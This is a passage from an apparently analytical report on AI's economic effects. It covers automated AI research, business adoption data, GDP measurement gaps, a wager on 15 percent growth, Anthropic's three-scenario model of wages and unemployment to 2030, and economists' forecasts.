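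Evidence on automated research comes mainly from the companies that build AI, where most of the work is done on computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) states that AI now writes most of the code inside these companies and is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. According to its abstract, the evidence that this could start an intelligence explosion is preliminary.

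In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organization used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). Agents therefore supplied about three quarters of all working days. This is not the share of research that AI has automated, because it measures how much agents worked rather than what they achieved. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and someone has to find and repair the agents' failures. If research tasks are complements, the work left to people also matters more than its share of working days suggests.

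If AI doubled the pace of a company's research, that would not show that the loop is explosive, because under Benjamin Jones's formula AI could produce a speed-up of that size without any feedback. Better evidence would be a rate of progress that kept rising while the number of researchers and spending on computing stayed the same. That comparison is difficult because AI companies have been increasing their spending rapidly.

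Staff surveys are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. METR (2026) criticized the small sample and the framing of the survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It added that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, shows another way that counts of code can mislead. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could only produce twice as much code. If a company's code output rises by more than that, either coding can substitute for other work or much of the extra code contributes little. A comment on Kwa's post describes the second possibility, in which a team can test more product ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

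None of these measurements covers research that needs a laboratory, a clinical trial or a factory, where ideas usually take much longer to test than changes to a program. In the simplified version of Davidson and colleagues' model, faster software research raises output in the rest of the economy only to the extent that AI then does useful work there. Benjamin Jones proposes measuring other fields separately by listing the tasks in each, comparing the cost of AI and human work on every task, and varying the inputs in experiments to estimate σ. PaperBench, a 2025 test, comes close to this for machine learning by dividing the replication of 20 research papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded individually. The best AI system at the time completed 21 percent of the work.

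## Adoption, demand and physical limits

Economists can accept that AI is improving very fast and still expect fairly ordinary growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They were responding to much higher figures from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

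### Thinking in levels

Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, and then working out the growth rate. The last column of this table allows for a slow start, with growth of 2 percent a year for the first five years.

| Income after 15 years | Steady yearly growth | Income after 30 years at that rate | Growth needed in years 6 to 15 after a slow start |
|---|---|---|---|
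| 1.35 times today's | 2% | 1.8 times | 2% |
| 2 times | 4.7% | 4 times | 6.1% |
| 4 times | 9.7% | 16 times | 13.7% |
| 10 times | 16.6% | 100 times | 24.7% |

Income per person would double in 15 years with growth of only 4.7 percent a year, but even that would be a break with history. US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year since 1870, as Conversable Economist notes, and electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change the long-run rate.

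The exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, but it is not evidence about AI, because people judge what is plausible by the growth they have lived through. Most people in China in 1990 would probably have guessed far too low if asked about future growth, since the country's output roughly quadrupled over the next 15 years.

Moll and Imas concede that a textbook growth model easily produces double-digit growth once machines replace labor, as in model economies that can buy digital workers. But they think such models implicitly assume five things. First, AI automates work quickly across the whole economy. Second, people keep spending heavily on what it automates. Third, someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it. Fourth, cyberattacks don't destroy much value. Fifth, AI automates research, so that technology advances explosively.

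### How quickly businesses adopt AI

Automation will be slow if businesses have to reorganize before a new technology pays off. Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. Owners who swapped the engine for a big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and the factory could be laid out to suit the flow of work. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* recounts Paul David's finding that American factories took nearly half a century after the invention of the dynamo to make such changes. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

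Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson attribute part of this lag to investment that is missing from the statistics. Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 units of output, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops 10 percent, even though the ten have built something valuable. If the same staff later make 120 units, the whole increase appears in the statistics as productivity growth, although part of it is a return on the earlier work. The three economists call this dip and later climb in measured productivity the productivity J-curve.

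Brynjolfsson thinks the United States is now entering the "harvest phase". He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the past decade, but said several more periods of sustained growth were needed to confirm a trend (Fortune, 2026). His estimate looks high compared with later official figures. Output in the private nonfarm business sector grew 2.6 percent that year, so output per hour there could have grown 2.7 percent only if total hours had fallen.

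The J-curve is also still hard to test, because weak productivity is consistent with both hidden investment and AI having no effect. The Congressional Budget Office nonetheless added an AI productivity effect to its baseline for the first time in February 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* criticizes this decision as premature.

Adoption is easier to observe. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share was about 18 percent.

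On the broader question, use rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to figures compiled by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Bureau then changed the wording again. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that the question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" because of an executive order. The first two results after the change, 24.2 and 25.0 percent, show no obvious break.

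If adoption keeps growing at the past year's pace of about 8 percentage points a year, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029. That would be seven years after ChatGPT appeared, compared with about four decades for electricity. But a business counts as a user even if it uses AI very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57 percent of the businesses using AI did so in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to help people with their tasks, and AI had reduced employment at just 2 percent of firms. Use also varies by sector. In May 2026 it was about 40 percent in information and 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

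Surveys of executives show higher adoption rates but similarly light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year, which is near the bottom of the OECD's range for labor productivity.

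*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found that adoption in the United States was "widespread but shallow", and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. The gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting. Forecasts that multiply exposed tasks by cost savings would miss much of these gains.

The best reply to the historical comparison is that AI can help install itself. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, whereas an AI agent can run on computers a business already has and write the software that connects it to the company's records. Some employees also use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it, according to the Census working paper. In a survey listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five US workers said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker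 or contractor.

Expected profits could also speed adoption. Firms that expect automation to be as profitable as it is in Potlogea and Ho's simulations have a reason not to wait forty years. The slow spread of electricity is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to office work. It is a better guide where adoption depends on robots, permits or power lines, which better software alone cannot supply. So far, the Census figures are much stronger evidence of fast adoption than of fast automation.

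### What people spend their money on

GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth rates of different products, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose output of automated products grows 50 percent a year while output of everything else grows 2 percent. If automated products account for half of all spending, the economy grows 26 percent. If they account for a fifth, it grows 11.6 percent, and if they account for a twentieth, it grows 4.4 percent. Growth of 10 percent therefore requires that they continue to account for about a sixth of spending, even as automation makes them cheaper.

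When tasks are complements, that share tends to fall, as it did for farming and computers. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano describes two ways human work could keep a large share of spending. First, Imas argues that people will spend more on goods and services they value partly because humans produce them. Second, Garicano himself argues that a job is more than a list of tasks, so AI can take over many of the tasks without replacing the person.

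Spending could also shift to scarce physical inputs that AI won't create more of, such as land and natural resources. Other shortages are already affecting prices, though building more capacity can eventually relieve them. Carollo and colleagues found that data center construction had pushed up the price of memory chips, and that AI's combined effects on prices were large enough to raise overall US inflation.

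The history of falling spending shares is strong evidence against growth from automating a fixed set of products, but weaker evidence against growth from AI that keeps automating new ones, because each newly automated product starts with a large share of spending. Nobody knows how much people would pay for a human to do work that AI did better, so the argument about human origin is still mostly conjecture. Physical limits look like the more dependable constraint, at least until robots are cheap.

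### Buyers and investors

In most long-run growth models, households either spend or invest everything they earn, so all output is bought. In real economies, demand sometimes falls short of output. If automation moves income from workers to owners who save more of it, and companies see too few customers to justify investing those savings, some of the new capacity will stand idle. Diane Coyle objects in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that almost all studies of AI concentrate on supply and few ask what the higher productivity would be for.

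For now, the US economy has the opposite problem of too much demand. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the boom's effect on demand. Data center construction alone raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the rise in stock prices, the total was about 0.6 percent. Since the economy was already at full employment and inflation was above target, the extra demand also led to higher interest rates, which hold back housing.

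A lack of buyers is therefore possible, but economists can't observe one today. Governments could also counter it by cutting interest rates or giving people money, but they couldn't relieve a shortage of land that way. A lack of investment is a more serious concern. Spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom, according to Epoch AI. In the earlier example of an economy that buys digital workers, 10 percent growth required total investment equal to 30 percent of output. Furman warns that if the stock market gains disappeared, much of the growth they brought could disappear too. A crash would also make new data centers harder to finance.

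### Cyberattacks and automated research

AI could also help attackers destroy some of the value it creates. Theft by itself mostly moves wealth between owners, so attacks have to stop production or make it more expensive to reduce GDP. Cutting one year's growth from 15 to 10 percent would take a loss of about 4 percent of output, equivalent to shutting down the whole economy for 16 days. Losses would have to increase every year to keep growth at 10 percent.

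An attack on power grids or payment systems could conceivably reach that scale, but there is no record from which to estimate how likely that is. Fear of attacks may slow growth more than the damage itself, because cautious firms would keep AI out of their most important systems and automate more slowly.

Moll and Imas's remaining condition is that AI automates research. This fails if ideas get harder to find faster than AI adds research effort, or if research runs short of something other than researchers, possibly computing power for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that the program would be perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute. If that is right, a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers but the same chips would still have to choose its experiments carefully.

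Even an explosion in research might not lead to one in output. The Foundation for American Innovation essay *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion, yet its growth forecast is orders of magnitude below those of Davidson or of Erdil and Besiroglu.

Still, Moll and Imas go too far when they say double-digit growth requires automated research. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth reaches 30 percent a year without any technical progress if digital workers are cheap enough and people save enough. Automated research makes such growth easier to reach and may be the most likely way to make digital workers that cheap.

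Requiring several conditions at once can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 percent. But they are probably not independent, because AI that could automate research could probably do much other work too, which would speed up adoption and attract investment. Moll and Imas's case therefore depends mostly on slow adoption and the shift of spending toward what is still scarce. Both have solid historical support, though it comes from technologies that could do far fewer tasks than AI may be able to do.

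### What GDP leaves out

Official statistics may understate what AI has already added to the economy. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that they understated US growth over the past year by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because they miss value created by the chip designer Nvidia.

Suppose Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it abroad for $40,000 to a company that builds servers. An American data center then buys the chip, inside a server, for $50,000. Nvidia's design work in the United States has added $30,000 of value. The statistics add the $50,000 purchase to GDP and subtract $50,000 as an import. They should also add $30,000 as an export, but customs records show no export because the chip was never shipped out of the United States, so the recorded contribution to GDP is zero.

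The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, told Epoch AI that customs documents lack the information needed to record such sales. Taiwan's accounts correctly leave out Nvidia's share, so the value is also missing from world GDP. It appears in gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, but that measure has larger errors.

If Epoch AI is right, the growth missing from a single year is about as large as the entire effect of data center construction in Furman's simulation. Furman's explanation that most of the equipment is imported would then be incomplete, since part of the import bill pays for American design. The gap could reach almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028, but only if Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially. Correcting it would credit the United States with more income from selling chips, but would not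 show whether AI makes its users, such as banks and hospitals, more productive.

Other estimates cover AI services as well as chips. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) summarizes work by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, who put the output of the US AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP. They find that this output, adjusted for quality, was growing about 2,600 percent a year, mostly because better algorithms got more out of each chip. That rate measures how much AI the sector can supply, and the value to users has almost certainly grown far more slowly. Some benefits may never enter GDP. For example, if AI-assisted medical research gave people more years of healthy life, they would be much better off even if their incomes stayed the same.

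### A bet on 15 percent

Moll has staked money on slow growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and four others agreed to in August 2026. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter through the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The bet measures growth from that earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population count includes only humans, even if official statistics someday include AI systems.

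The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if the chance of such a boom is 20 percent. The odds don't establish what either side believes, partly because money would be worth less to the fast-growth side if it won, since the world would suddenly be much richer.

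The bet also leaves a wide gap between the two forecasts. If growth were 12 percent a year, Moll would win the money even though his and Imas's claim about double-digit growth would be wrong. The official GDP series decides the outcome, so the fast-growth side could lose a close case if the statistics still left out Nvidia's contribution.

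## Modest and extreme assumptions run through one model

A bet on GDP can show who was right about growth, but not whether the loser misjudged AI or the economy. Economists can separate these errors by keeping the model of the economy fixed and changing only the assumptions about AI. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, takes this approach. The paper, by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory, follows the US economy to the start of 2030 in three scenarios, called modest, substantial and extreme. The authors do not present these as predictions and assign them no probabilities.

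Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in what people believe about the technology's power. But the paper lists every input with its source, and Anthropic's interactive version, *What will our economic future look like?*, lets readers enter their own. Several economists with very different views, including Acemoglu, Moll and Restrepo, commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions.

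### Five inputs

The model divides each task into instances, so reviewing contracts is a task and reviewing one contract is an instance. In the model, AI can affect only tasks in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of US workers. Five inputs describe what AI does in production.

| Input | Meaning | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
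| Tasks affected | Share of people's work that AI is able to do or help with, weighted by pay | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | Share of the instances of those tasks in which someone actually uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per use | Fall in the cost of an instance, as a logarithm | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share automated | Share of AI use that replaces the worker instead of helping | 50% | 75% | 90% |
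| New tasks | New tasks for people per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The values are for 2030. The gains are in logarithms and mean that AI makes an instance 26, 36 or 55 percent cheaper. Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of people's work that involves AI, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent.

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with 14 percent of tasks affected and diffusion of 10 percent, so AI is involved in only 1.4 percent of work. The 14 percent comes from records of how people use Claude at work, with uses that only assist a person counted as half. Claude is one of several AI assistants, so the figure is only a proxy for AI use in general. The 10 percent is a judgment by Anthropic's economists. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but they used it for few tasks and not every time, so the economists chose a lower number.

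The 2030 values are assumptions, though some have a basis in data. The range for tasks affected roughly spans what Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible for language models. A ratio of 0.5 new tasks per automated task is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1987 to 2017. In the four decades before that, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation. The extreme scenario differs from both periods because it assumes no new tasks. It also assumes a large increase in diffusion, from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years.

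### How much each input matters

To a first approximation,

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × tasks affected × diffusion × gain per use

where 0.6 is the labor share before AI. This is Hulten's theorem, which Acemoglu also used. The three scenarios give

- modest: 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.7 percent
- substantial: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 3.2 percent
- extreme: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 14.4 percent

Each input in the formula at most triples between the modest and extreme scenarios, but the result rises twentyfold because the inputs are multiplied together. The modest result is close to the 0.66 percent gain Acemoglu expects over ten years, though it arrives in about half that time.

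The share automated and the number of new tasks don't appear in the formula. A given cost saving raises productivity by the same amount whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. But both inputs affect how much capital the economy uses and who earns the income, as the next table shows. It starts from the modest scenario and raises one input at a time to its extreme value (for new tasks, it lowers the ratio to zero). The last three columns apply the paper's exact equations to an economy where displaced workers find new jobs immediately, and leave out the small gain from new ideas.

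| Input changed | TFP, first approximation | GDP | Average wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.7% | +1.6% | +0.6% | 59.4% |
| Tasks affected | +1.8% | +4.1% | +1.5% | 58.5% |
| Diffusion | +2.2% | +4.9% | +1.8% | 58.2% |
| Gain per use | +1.9% | +2.7% | +2.1% | 59.6% |
| Share automated | +0.7% | +2.1% | +0.3% | 59.0% |
| New tasks | +0.7% | +2.4% | +0.2% | 58.7% |

Diffusion has the largest effect on GDP, mainly because it varies most between the scenarios. Doubling any of the first three inputs would double the TFP gain. With all five inputs at their extreme values, the equations give a GDP gain of about 43 percent, but the gain falls to about 12 percent if diffusion alone stays at 20 percent. In this model, extremely capable AI that businesses are slow to use would therefore produce results much nearer the substantial scenario than the extreme one.

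Wages depend most on the gain from each use of AI. When AI does the same amount of work more cheaply, the savings raise demand for everything else, including the work people still do. Replacing more workers or creating fewer new tasks also raises GDP by drawing in more capital, but it leaves the average wage lower than in the modest scenario.

The model may overstate the importance of diffusion because it sets the elasticity of substitution at 0.5 between any two instances, even two instances of the same task. A contract review by AI is therefore as poor a substitute for a contract review by a lawyer as it is for a sales call. The model treats the two reviews as separate inputs, but in practice a client could take both contracts to the cheaper reviewer, and diffusion would then respond to the cost saving.

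### From productivity to GDP

The full model adds capital, new ideas and unemployment. These are its results for the start of 2030, with levels compared to an economy without AI.

| Result | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
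| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the exact solution gives a slightly smaller TFP gain than the first approximation. This is because tasks are complements, so further savings matter less on tasks that AI has already made cheap.

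GDP rises more than TFP because of capital deepening. In the modest scenario, the capital stock is 2.3 percent larger and capital has a weight of 0.4 in output, so capital adds 0.9 percent to GDP. TFP adds another 0.7 percent, for a total of 1.6 percent. In the extreme scenario, capital contributes more than one and a half times as much as TFP, and unemployment offsets some of the gain. Automation requires extra capital even when it barely reduces costs, because machines have to do the work of the people they displace.

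Growth of 15.4 percent a year would be fast enough for MacAskill to win his bet against Moll, but the model produces it only during a transition in which AI spreads very quickly. The growth can't last because AI can affect at most the 62 percent of work that is in cognitive occupations. If AI did all of that work at no cost, TFP would rise about 2.6-fold under the exact formula, and physical work would then limit output. At the extreme scenario's 2030 pace, the economy would use up the rest of that gain in about 13 years.

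The scenarios are also hard to tell apart in their early years. For mid-2026, the first approximation gives a TFP gain of 0.3 to 0.4 percent in all three, which fits the finding that AI's effect on national statistics is still small. By the start of 2028, the paper's adoption curves imply gains of about 0.4, 0.9 and 2.7 percent. TFP growth has varied by several percentage points from one year to the next, so the modest and substantial scenarios could look the same in the productivity data until 2028 or later. Direct measurements of the inputs should be more informative. Korinek says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* that the next year or two will show how rapidly capabilities, adoption and productivity gains are rising.

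### Wages and unemployment

In the model, AI reduces the demand for cognitive workers, and those who lose their jobs mostly have to find work in other occupations. A software engineer needs time to become an electrician, and other employers need time to create jobs. Wages in cognitive occupations also adjust slowly. Each year they close half the gap between their current level and the level at which everyone would have a job, and until they reach that level, firms lay people off.

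In the substantial scenario, AI displaces about 2.5 percent of all workers by 2030, and 1.8 percent have already moved to another occupation, according to Anthropic's interactive version of the model. In the extreme scenario, AI displaces nearly 14 percent, and fewer than half of those workers find new jobs (NPR, 2026).

How the losses divide between lower pay and lost jobs depends on how quickly wages adjust, which economists can't measure well. If cognitive wages in the extreme scenario adjusted immediately, they would fall 42 percent and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If the wage gap took seven years to halve, those still employed would earn 2.8 percent more than without AI, but 24 percent would be out of work. Anthropic's economists chose a half-life of one year because they expect employers to cut pay faster after a large, visible and permanent shock. That is plausible,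 but it is a guess, and the 17.9 percent unemployment rate depends on it.

The 34 percent rise in other wages depends on the model's assumption that robotics will not progress rapidly. As AI makes designs, permits and paperwork cheaper, demand grows for the construction workers and nurses who do the rest, and there are too few of them. Robots that could do much of this work would compete with these workers, who gain most in the extreme scenario, and with the office workers trying to move into their jobs.

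Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because their share of income falls from about 60 percent to 45 percent while GDP is 32 percent larger. Nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. Restoring cognitive workers' lost income would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. According to the paper, no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

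### Where the capital comes from

Korinek and Suh's race between automation and investment returns here in a simpler form. Owners of capital and workers divide the TFP gain between them:

0.6 × rise in wages + 0.4 × rise in the return to capital ≈ TFP gain

where the return is the rent that capital earns before depreciation. In the substantial scenario, the gain is 3.2 percent. If the return stayed the same, wages would rise by 5.4 percent. But AI increases the demand for capital and pushes its return up 4.6 percent, so capital takes about 1.8 of the 3.2 points. By the exact equations, that leaves workers with a wage gain of about 1.9 percent.

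The outcome depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to its return. The baseline assumes that capital increases by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the return. The next table varies this response in the extreme scenario.

| Extra capital for each 1% rise in the return | GDP | Average wage | Capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +21.3% | −9.2% | +33.5% |
| 3% (baseline) | +32.4% | +9.7% | +56.3% |
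| 6% | +37.2% | +18.3% | +67.1% |
| Unlimited | +43.3% | +30.1% | +82.2% |

The same AI can therefore raise the average wage by almost a third or lower it by almost a tenth. Even in the substantial scenario, wages fall 1.6 percent if capital responds weakly. Workers do worst when AI replaces many of them for a modest cost saving. In one example, AI has the same capability, adoption and gain per use as in the substantial scenario, but it automates 90 percent of what it affects and creates no new tasks. Changing occupation is as hard as in the extreme scenario, and the supply of capital is weak. GDP rises 7.2 percent, but compensating cognitive workers would take 84 percent of that gain.

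The baseline looks favorable to workers. Anthropic's economists concede that their value of 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply, but they argue that automated office work mostly needs computing equipment, which firms can finance worldwide and build in a year or two.

The assumption is harder to accept in dollars. Without AI, the model's capital stock would be about 3.5 times GDP, or roughly $117 trillion, in 2030. The extreme scenario adds 56 percent, or about $66 trillion, in three and a half years. That is almost $19 trillion a year, about half of GDP, on top of ordinary investment. In early 2026, AI investment was 1.4 percent of GDP. Even with the weakest response in the table, the economy would need about $11 trillion a year. The model contains no saving decisions, so it doesn't test whether people would save that much.

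Adding them could change the results a great deal. With the preferences that Korinek and Suh assume, households whose consumption was growing 15 percent a year would want a return of about 34 percent after depreciation, but the extreme scenario gives them 8.3 percent. The Anthropic paper acknowledges that linking the return to growth could raise the return substantially, and says a future version will include such a link. A higher return would leave less of the TFP gain for wages, so the extreme scenario's 10 percent wage gain is one of its least secure results.

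### What the inputs cannot reconcile

Changing five inputs to the model is enough to raise its forecast from something like Acemoglu's to growth of 15 percent a year. But some disagreements are about the equations themselves, and changing the inputs can't capture those.

| Model | Horizon | Final share of tasks automated | σ | Can investment create labor? | Research feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
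| Acemoglu | Ten years | 4.6% affected, by automation or assistance | Not needed for small changes | No | None |
| Korinek and Suh | Unlimited | 100%, or ever closer to it | 0.5 | Yes, for all work once every task is automated | Only in an extension |
| *GATE* | From 2025, with no end date | 100% | 0.61 | Yes, as digital workers on automated tasks | AI software and hardware only |
| Jones and Tonetti | Past 2075 | 97%, 100%, or ever closer to 100% | 0.3 | For all work only if the last tasks are automated | Strong, and it speeds up automation |
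| Anthropic | Start of 2030 | 2%, 9% or 27%; never above 62% | 0.5 | Only for cognitive tasks that AI automates | Weak, with no effect on AI itself |

The percentages in the third column don't all measure the same thing. Acemoglu's is a share of GDP. Anthropic's is a share of the work people did in 2024, while Jones and Tonetti include tasks automated long ago, so their figure had already reached 81 percent in 2023.

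Values of σ between 0.3 and 0.61 all make tasks complements, and the choice among them matters little when AI changes only a small part of the economy. The final share of tasks automated matters much more. In the talk *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2025) called labor the bottleneck of the industrial age and expected it to become "reproducible" in the age of AI. In the Anthropic model, only part of cognitive work becomes reproducible. The talk's fastest scenario had AGI arriving within two to five years. The model's extreme scenario is cautious by comparison, since people still do 70 percent of their old work without AI at the start of 2030. It doesn't cover the case where human work stops being scarce, which is when wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

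The Anthropic model also treats computing equipment like any other capital, so a reader can enter very fast progress in AI without checking whether the world could build enough chips for it. In GATE, chips get more expensive when purchases rise quickly, which limits how soon AI can learn new tasks.

The model's treatment of research raises the same problem. AI affects research only by raising GDP, which enlarges a research budget set as a share of GDP. In the extreme scenario, this leaves the stock of ideas just 0.6 percent higher by 2030. If the extra research input then stayed at that level forever, the stock would end up about 10 percent higher. New ideas make people more productive but don't improve AI or automate anything. Yet Anthropic writes that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself recursively, so the inputs already include the effect of self-improvement,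 above all in the gain per use. Davidson and colleagues tried to work out whether such a feedback loop would take off, whereas a reader of the Anthropic paper has to decide that before choosing the inputs. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The reviewers disagreed about the scenarios too. Some considered the extreme one a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. That last doubt concerns a premise of the model rather than an input: demand for a task rises by only half as much as its cost falls (σ = 0.5), so even AI that only helps workers pushes some of them out. Programming could gain jobs if cheaper software led customers to want far more of it, but setting σ at 0.5 rules that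 out.

The Anthropic model also omits further progress in machines that were already in use before 2024, although it lets AI get better at newly automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti found that most past growth came from handing more and more tasks to machines that were improving quickly. According to the paper, further progress in the older machines could both add to growth and support the labor share, since cheaper machine work makes human work relatively scarce.

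The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out robots. By then, surveys and company records may have established how widely firms use AI and how much each use saves. They would provide much less evidence about whether AI can eventually do the remaining work. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, growth approaches 18 percent a year if AI can do that work, and stays near 2 percent if automation keeps advancing slowly but never covers all work.

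## What economists say they expect

An economist can build a model in which AI does every task and still think that outcome unlikely. The spread of economic models of AGI since 2022 could therefore reflect a change in economists' beliefs, or only in the range of cases they are willing to study.

### More attention to extreme outcomes

Some economists have begun to study extreme outcomes seriously. A 2024 workshop at Asilomar in California covered the economics of transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published a research agenda on it in 2025. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a volume in 2026, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which includes Restrepo's chapter on wages after AGI.

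In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter about AI. According to a headline listed in Feedbagel's *What Economists Are Missing About AI*, more than 200 economists warned that AI's impact could exceed that of the Industrial Revolution.

This shows that economists are paying attention to AGI, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is. Someone who gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving soon may still consider it the most important subject in economics, because so much would change if it did. People who sign the same warning about what AI could do can also hold very different views of how likely that is. Economists who choose to attend workshops on transformative AI may not be typical of the profession.

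Press reports of a change in mood are also imprecise about its size. Tom Chivers, summarizing a New York Times article for Semafor, wrote that economists had mostly doubted AI was behind rising graduate unemployment but were starting to take the possibility of disruption seriously. That could mean they raised their estimate of its probability from 1 percent to 5, or from 5 to 30.

### Three descriptions of 2030

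For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected numerical forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organizations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average to answer.

Respondents first gave the probability that each of three descriptions would best match AI at the end of 2030.

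| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Does nearly all such jobs of up to five days | Outperforms every freelance engineer |
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories with human assistants and improves existing technology | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
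| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do it in any US home as fast as most people | Do chores and fix plumbing in any home, faster than most people |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

AI experts put 62 percent on moderate or rapid progress combined, close to the economists' figure. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do it today. The descriptions cover only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how much of it businesses would use.

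Parts of the slow description already look out of date because METR's time horizon for public models now exceeds a working day, though robots are further behind.

### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

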